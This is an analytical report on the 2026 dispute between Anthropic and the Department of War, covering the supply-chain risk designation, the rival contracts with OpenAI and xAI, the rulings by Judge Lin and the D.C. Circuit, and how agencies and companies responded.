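About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth went further in his own. He ordered the designation and wrote that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made no exception for business unrelated to defence.

Taken literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from its suppliers as well as its customers. Its cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also serve the Pentagon, so each would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic. Amazon and Google each owned at least 10 percent of Anthropic, and the ban would at least have stopped them from investing more.

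The ban's effect on chips is less certain. Anthropic would have lost access to Amazon's and Google's own chips along with the cloud contracts. Nvidia sells mostly through other companies, but the terms "supplier" and "partner" are broad enough to include a chip designer whose products reach the military indirectly. Even if the ban had not applied to Nvidia, it could have applied to many of the companies that build and house its chips, because they also sell to the Pentagon. The ban would also have blocked Anthropic's May lease from SpaceX, a major military contractor, if a court had not already suspended the ban.

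Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon's business but not without computing power. The ban, carried out by Anthropic's own suppliers, would therefore have turned a $200 million contract dispute into a threat to the company's existence. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect usually requires a law that lets the state give such an order, and the government later conceded that Hegseth had none. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon could still enforce the ban by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

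Amazon and Google would have had strong reasons to resist. If they had cut off Anthropic, they would have lost an important cloud customer and damaged their own investments, much as Microsoft would have if it had cut off OpenAI in 2023. They could also have pointed out that Hegseth's post contradicted itself. He ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, but he immediately barred Palantir and Amazon, through which Claude largely reached the military, from dealing with Anthropic.

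Anthropic read the designation much more narrowly. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. The government's lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Until then, a cautious contractor had only Hegseth's words to go by, and he had called his decision "final".

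### Essential supplier or security threat

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

The two ideas are compatible in everyday terms. A customer that relies on one supplier has good reason to worry about that supplier refusing, and the more essential the product, the greater the worry. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael acknowledged in a podcast interview that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department. The six-month phase-out also makes sense if removing the model takes months.

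But the statutes concern sabotage by a hostile party, not dependence on a stubborn vendor. Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed an "all lawful uses" clause. If he had feared sabotage, that signature should not have reassured him, since a saboteur could sign the clause and break it. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, which implies that accepting the clause would not have removed the danger.

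Michael's conduct is also hard to reconcile with his memorandum. On 2 March he described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable risk. Two days later, with the designation already signed, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". It seems more likely that he exaggerated the threat to get a better deal than that he feared Anthropic would poison its own model.

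### The argument for the government

Americans elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. If a supplier can add prohibitions, its executives gain influence over defence policy that voters did not give them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to a vendor that refused to support an ally it disliked. The government can argue that Congress should close any gaps in surveillance law.

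Vendor-written rules also face practical objections. The same model may help both to intercept a missile and to choose a target, so a rule that depends on the kind of weapon is hard to apply in combat. If every vendor set its own terms, a commander using several models would have to remember the rules for each one. Michael wanted "the same exact terms" for all suppliers because he needed several interchangeable ones.

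The government also argued that it could not depend on Anthropic. Michael described Claude as a black box whose developer could build in hidden biases or change its behavior during a war. He also objected to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic trains the model to hold, as an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". A military that gives a model important work needs to know that the model won't refuse an order for reasons its developer never mentioned.

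The government had two incidents to support this, but neither is strong evidence. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company took no action to stop it.

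The worry about black boxes is reasonable and applies to every supplier of such models. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than its competitors, so the only remaining difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic's leaders. The Next Web noted that Michael held shares in xAI, one of those competitors. This gives Anthropic grounds to question his motives, though it was Trump and Hegseth who announced the penalties.

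### The argument for the vendor

Anthropic argued that a company that knows how its product fails may refuse to sell it for jobs the product would do badly. Amodei wrote that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He offered to work with the department on research to make the models more reliable, but said the department had not accepted. Anthropic also feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

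His second objection to surveillance was that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. That mattered less when few officials had time to go through the records, but AI can do so automatically and on a huge scale. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore do little to prevent the surveillance Anthropic feared.

The government's appeal to democracy is a better answer to the objection about surveillance than to the one about weapons. Anthropic has useful knowledge about the technical question of whether its model is reliable enough to choose targets, and Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day. But the company has no special authority on how much of Americans' data the government should be able to analyse, which is a political question. It can reply that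 it was only declining to take part, not making law for anyone else.

Anthropic also stressed that the department had worked under the same limits since it began using Claude, and that the company knew of no mission the limits had obstructed. That makes the sudden urgency hard to explain. It also suggests that the limits had caused neither side much trouble, and that by February both were mainly defending a principle.

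Whether Anthropic had anything like a veto depends on how easily the military could replace Claude. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic's refusal could not stop the military from doing anything for long. If Claude was irreplaceable, the fear of a veto was more serious, but driving Anthropic away would have harmed the military first. Replacing Claude was probably possible but slow, since the department could sign another supplier in a day but needed months to rebuild the systems that used Claude.

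The government's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic accepted that. But it does not explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should not use Claude to write invoices.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day, OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and claimed that the contract protected the same two limits as Anthropic's and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. It updated the page on 2 March after negotiating stronger language on surveillance.

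| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data the government has bought |
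| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters and its security-cleared staff |

The clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on rules that the department can partly write itself. If the department stopped requiring human control in some situation, the published wording would no longer prohibit autonomous use there. OpenAI says the contract ties the department to the laws and policies in force when it signed. The published extract only partly supports this, because it gives the date of the 2023 directive that requires testing of autonomous systems but gives no date for the policies that require human control. Other parts of the contract may settle the point.

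OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The military can reach the model only through the cloud, whereas OpenAI expects a fully autonomous weapon to need a copy on the device itself. Cloud-only access is an obstacle to some weapons, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a working connection.

The surveillance terms improved a great deal in three days. The first version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing law defines it. The March version covers data the government has bought, the gap Amodei had identified. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies could not use its models without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for the military to collect information about Americans while looking for something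 else.

OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs filters on the military's requests, can update those filters, and expects them to show whether anyone has crossed its limits. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a vendor could interfere with a model during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

A State Department official, Jeremy Lewin, said that xAI had accepted terms like OpenAI's for Grok on classified systems, with references to existing law and agreed safety mechanisms. He called them the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. It is hard to tell from the emails whether the offers were equal. Amodei complained on 26 February that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and OpenAI got its clause on bought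 data only after Anthropic had been punished. Google was already supplying Gemini for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, and in early March Michael was still trying to bring it onto classified systems.

The rival deals weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the department could show that other leading developers would accept its main clause. In an internal message that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He apologised for the message's tone the next day. OpenAI said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and had asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

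Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, supported its request in court to suspend the designation. In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies argued that the penalties would discourage the experts who best understand AI from openly discussing how it could go catastrophically wrong.

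## The court rulings on the Anthropic blacklist and what the blacklist did

Anthropic sued the Department of Defense in two courts on 9 March 2026. A judge in San Francisco struck down most of what the government had done to the company, but an appeals court in Washington upheld its exclusion from Pentagon contracts. The rulings can both stand because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and each court ruled on only one of them.

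### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's letters of 3 March extended the designation to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A company can challenge a designation under the 2010 law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in an ordinary federal trial court. It must bring a challenge under the 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice, as Lawfare explained. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases.

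The few differences between the laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk largely decided the outcome.

| | 2010 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
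| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Warning to the company | None required, but the secretary must explain the decision to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |

An adversary who subverts a system is plainly an enemy. "Manipulate" can be neutral, since people manipulate levers and spreadsheets without meaning harm.

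### Judge Lin's rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case under the 2010 law. Anthropic also asked her to block Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company. On 26 March she suspended all three measures while the case continued. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quoted her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the law let the government brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. On 27 August, after the government produced the documents behind its decisions, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

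Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for imposing them. The government replied that this was a contract dispute that did not involve speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had argued publicly about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and weapons.

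Most of the evidence of motive came from the government. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum said the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked under Anthropic's limits for about two years without recording a supply-chain concern, and it imposed the penalties the day after Amodei publicly refused its terms.

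The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Michael had kept negotiating after Amodei's statement, and the government argued that he would hardly have done so if the statement had been the problem. Lin concluded instead that officials were willing to make a deal with Anthropic in private once they had punished it in public. Michael's emails fit either view, but his memorandum is harder for the government to explain because it lists the company's dealings with the press among the reasons for the designation.

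Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because the measures reached far beyond the government's own contracts, and that Anthropic would have won even if it had applied. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could constitutionally cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

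Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the penalties took effect. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit had held that the government must notify such a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before labelling it, unless there is a specific reason for urgency.

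She called Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings a "secondary boycott", which means pressuring a company by penalising those who trade with it. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban and asked her to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. But he had never withdrawn it, and in March the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an order blocking it.

On the designation, Lin held that the 2010 law targets covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters discussed none.

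Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as some claims against agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. Her ruling protected Anthropic's other business but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, stop using Claude and end its contracts by lawful means.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, which Lin allowed it to do, but a weaker reason for penalties that reached the Treasury and private companies with no military work.

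### The appeals court's decision

The D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under the 2018 law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk reported that the refusal left the designation in place for defence contracts, while Lin's injunction protected Anthropic's work for other agencies.

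On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, which can deny the user a function.

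As evidence that this mattered in practice, the judges said Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". They also said the Pentagon had come to doubt whether Claude would work as needed after the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Lin had given little weight to that question or to the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

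Hegseth could impose the blacklist only if no milder measure was reasonably available. On this requirement, the majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" rather than examine every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. That standard is generous, because the requirement will seldom restrain a secretary if the effort of looking for a milder measure is enough to make it count as unavailable.

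Anthropic complained that Hegseth had claimed urgency to avoid giving it notice. The majority held that any error was harmless, because the department sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on 3 June. The majority also held that the need for speed satisfied the Constitution.

The majority's finding on speech seems to contradict Lin's, but the two rulings addressed partly different questions. The majority ruled that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin's finding rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms, not on its general support for regulation. She was also judging openly hostile posts by Trump and Hegseth, while the appeals court was judging only a formal procurement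 decision. However, Michael's memorandum supported the designation in both cases, and it can be read as showing that both the refusal and the criticism motivated the Pentagon.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The same conduct can therefore make Anthropic a supply-chain risk under one statute but not the other.

Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. Because the list also includes sabotage and malicious functions, she thought the word should cover only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority has a reasonable reply based on the statute's text, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "an adversary".

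Her warning about the consequences is more persuasive. She wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of these companies could meet the definition under the majority's reading. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary, but after this decision courts are likely to accept that finding in most cases.

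### Whether Anthropic can control a deployed model

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If that were true, the company would have had a chokepoint in the strict sense, because no substitute could have arrived in time.

The evidence before Lin contradicted him. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud provider test it before anyone uses it. After that the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov has a safeguard that scores requests for risk, but it cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon tests that model before deciding whether to install it.

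The government changed its argument as this became clear. On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

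In its April order, the D.C. Circuit had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered that it had no back door or "remote 'kill switch'". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The courts therefore disagreed more about which models mattered than about what Anthropic could do. Lin held that future models could not justify emergency measures, because the Pentagon would decide whether to install them. The appeals majority thought that a military that needs new versions is still exposed to the supplier's choices, even if it can refuse any particular version.

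The seriousness of that exposure depends on how much testing can reveal. Testers should notice if a model refuses ordinary military requests, but a flaw designed to appear only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find. In the California case, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests of Claude had missed anything, and did not claim that its own audit had found tampering.

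A developer in Anthropic's position keeps some leverage because it can train the next version to refuse more, or decline to supply one, but this leverage works slowly. Windsurf had less than five days to adjust when Anthropic cut its direct capacity in 2025, but the Pentagon's copy would keep running. The Pentagon's daily loss (L in the earlier calculation) would therefore start near zero and grow only as the model fell behind newer ones, giving it time to move to another supplier. A company that runs the servers has more leverage because it could in principle stop the model immediately, although nobody in this dispute threatened to do so.

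Training a model to refuse also carries a legal risk after the September decision, because the majority treated the power to build in restrictions as part of the danger. A developer that wants to limit military use has the most leverage before delivery, when it can still refuse to sell.

### Federal agencies and the Pentagon's own removal

Civilian agencies dropped Claude very quickly. Several acted within hours of Trump's post, before Hegseth had signed any designation.

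| Date in 2026 | Agency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a shared government platform |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude |
| 2 March | Treasury | Announced it was ending all use, and removed the models that week |
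| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until it received further guidance |

Switching from Claude was probably easy for most of the agencies. The government's lawyers called their choices among optional AI models "internal IT housekeeping", which suggests that few depended heavily on Claude. Lin ruled that eight civilian agencies had unlawfully stopped using it. After her March injunction, the government removed the labels and cleared the way for employees and contractors to use Claude again, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. It is unclear how many agencies went back to it.

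In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by the start of September, and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies. Lin's injunction did not stop the removal, because the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force.

By 8 April the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun to remove Claude, according to the D.C. Circuit. It is unclear how much the Pentagon was still using Claude when the deadline passed. The long timetable is evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, since the Treasury needed less than a week to remove it.

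### What Anthropic lost

The largest losses Anthropic described to Lin were forecasts. If all the measures took effect, it expected its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients to fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about their relationship with the company. In the most concrete loss in Lin's order, a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

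The threat frightened companies that the designation did not legally cover. Several law firms suggested that Pentagon contractors might do best to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. Technology trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". The associations were arguing for Anthropic, but their complaint is more credible because some of their members could have gained from its removal.

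The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little harm, and cited reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures by then. The D.C. Circuit's judges noted in April that the dispute may even have helped Anthropic. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes", and that Claude had reached second place in the App Store.

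The full blacklist was in force for only 27 days, from Trump's post to the injunction, so nobody can say whether the forecasts were right. Anthropic was spending heavily on computing power by the autumn, which suggests it was not in serious trouble. However, it grew while a court order kept most of its market open, so its growth shows that it could survive losing the Pentagon but is little evidence of whether it could have survived the wider ban.

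### How the cloud companies responded

In the first week of March, weeks before Lin's injunction, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all said that customers could keep using Claude through their platforms for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They followed Anthropic's narrow reading of the designation rather than the wider ban in Hegseth's post. That ban could have destroyed Anthropic only if all three had obeyed it.

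The government's lawyers later accepted most of that reading in court. According to Wiley Connect, they said the designation under the 2010 law would not even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, as a tool to write software for a Pentagon security system. The Pentagon could still forbid this by other means. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) said the restrictions that survived in September covered the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

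The cloud companies had commercial reasons to take the narrow view, but they risked the Pentagon holding that decision against them in future contracts. The Pentagon also depended on them, though, and would have struggled to punish all three at once. Smaller contractors had no such protection, which may be why the known losses came from Anthropic's partners and customers rather than its suppliers.

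### The government's work on Mythos

The government was soon working with Anthropic again. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in software. Anthropic had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on the model.

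Lin cited press reports from that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which was still excluding Anthropic as a security risk under the 2018 law. Lin saw this as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The government might answer that an agency can test a model for finding software flaws without trusting its developer in combat, but it gave her no evidence to explain the collaboration.

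The June order that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 relied on export controls rather than procurement law. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced that crackdown to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon had kept selling Claude during the Pentagon dispute, so a supplier that resists one government measure against its customer may still help bring about another.

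### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Appeals courts grant few such requests. The petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Pentagon's exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

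The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment in August made the appeal largely moot, because a temporary injunction normally ends when the judge decides the case. The government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal the final judgment, and it is unclear whether it did. Unless a higher court reverses Lin, civilian agencies may use Claude, and companies that work for the Pentagon may use it in their non-Pentagon work.
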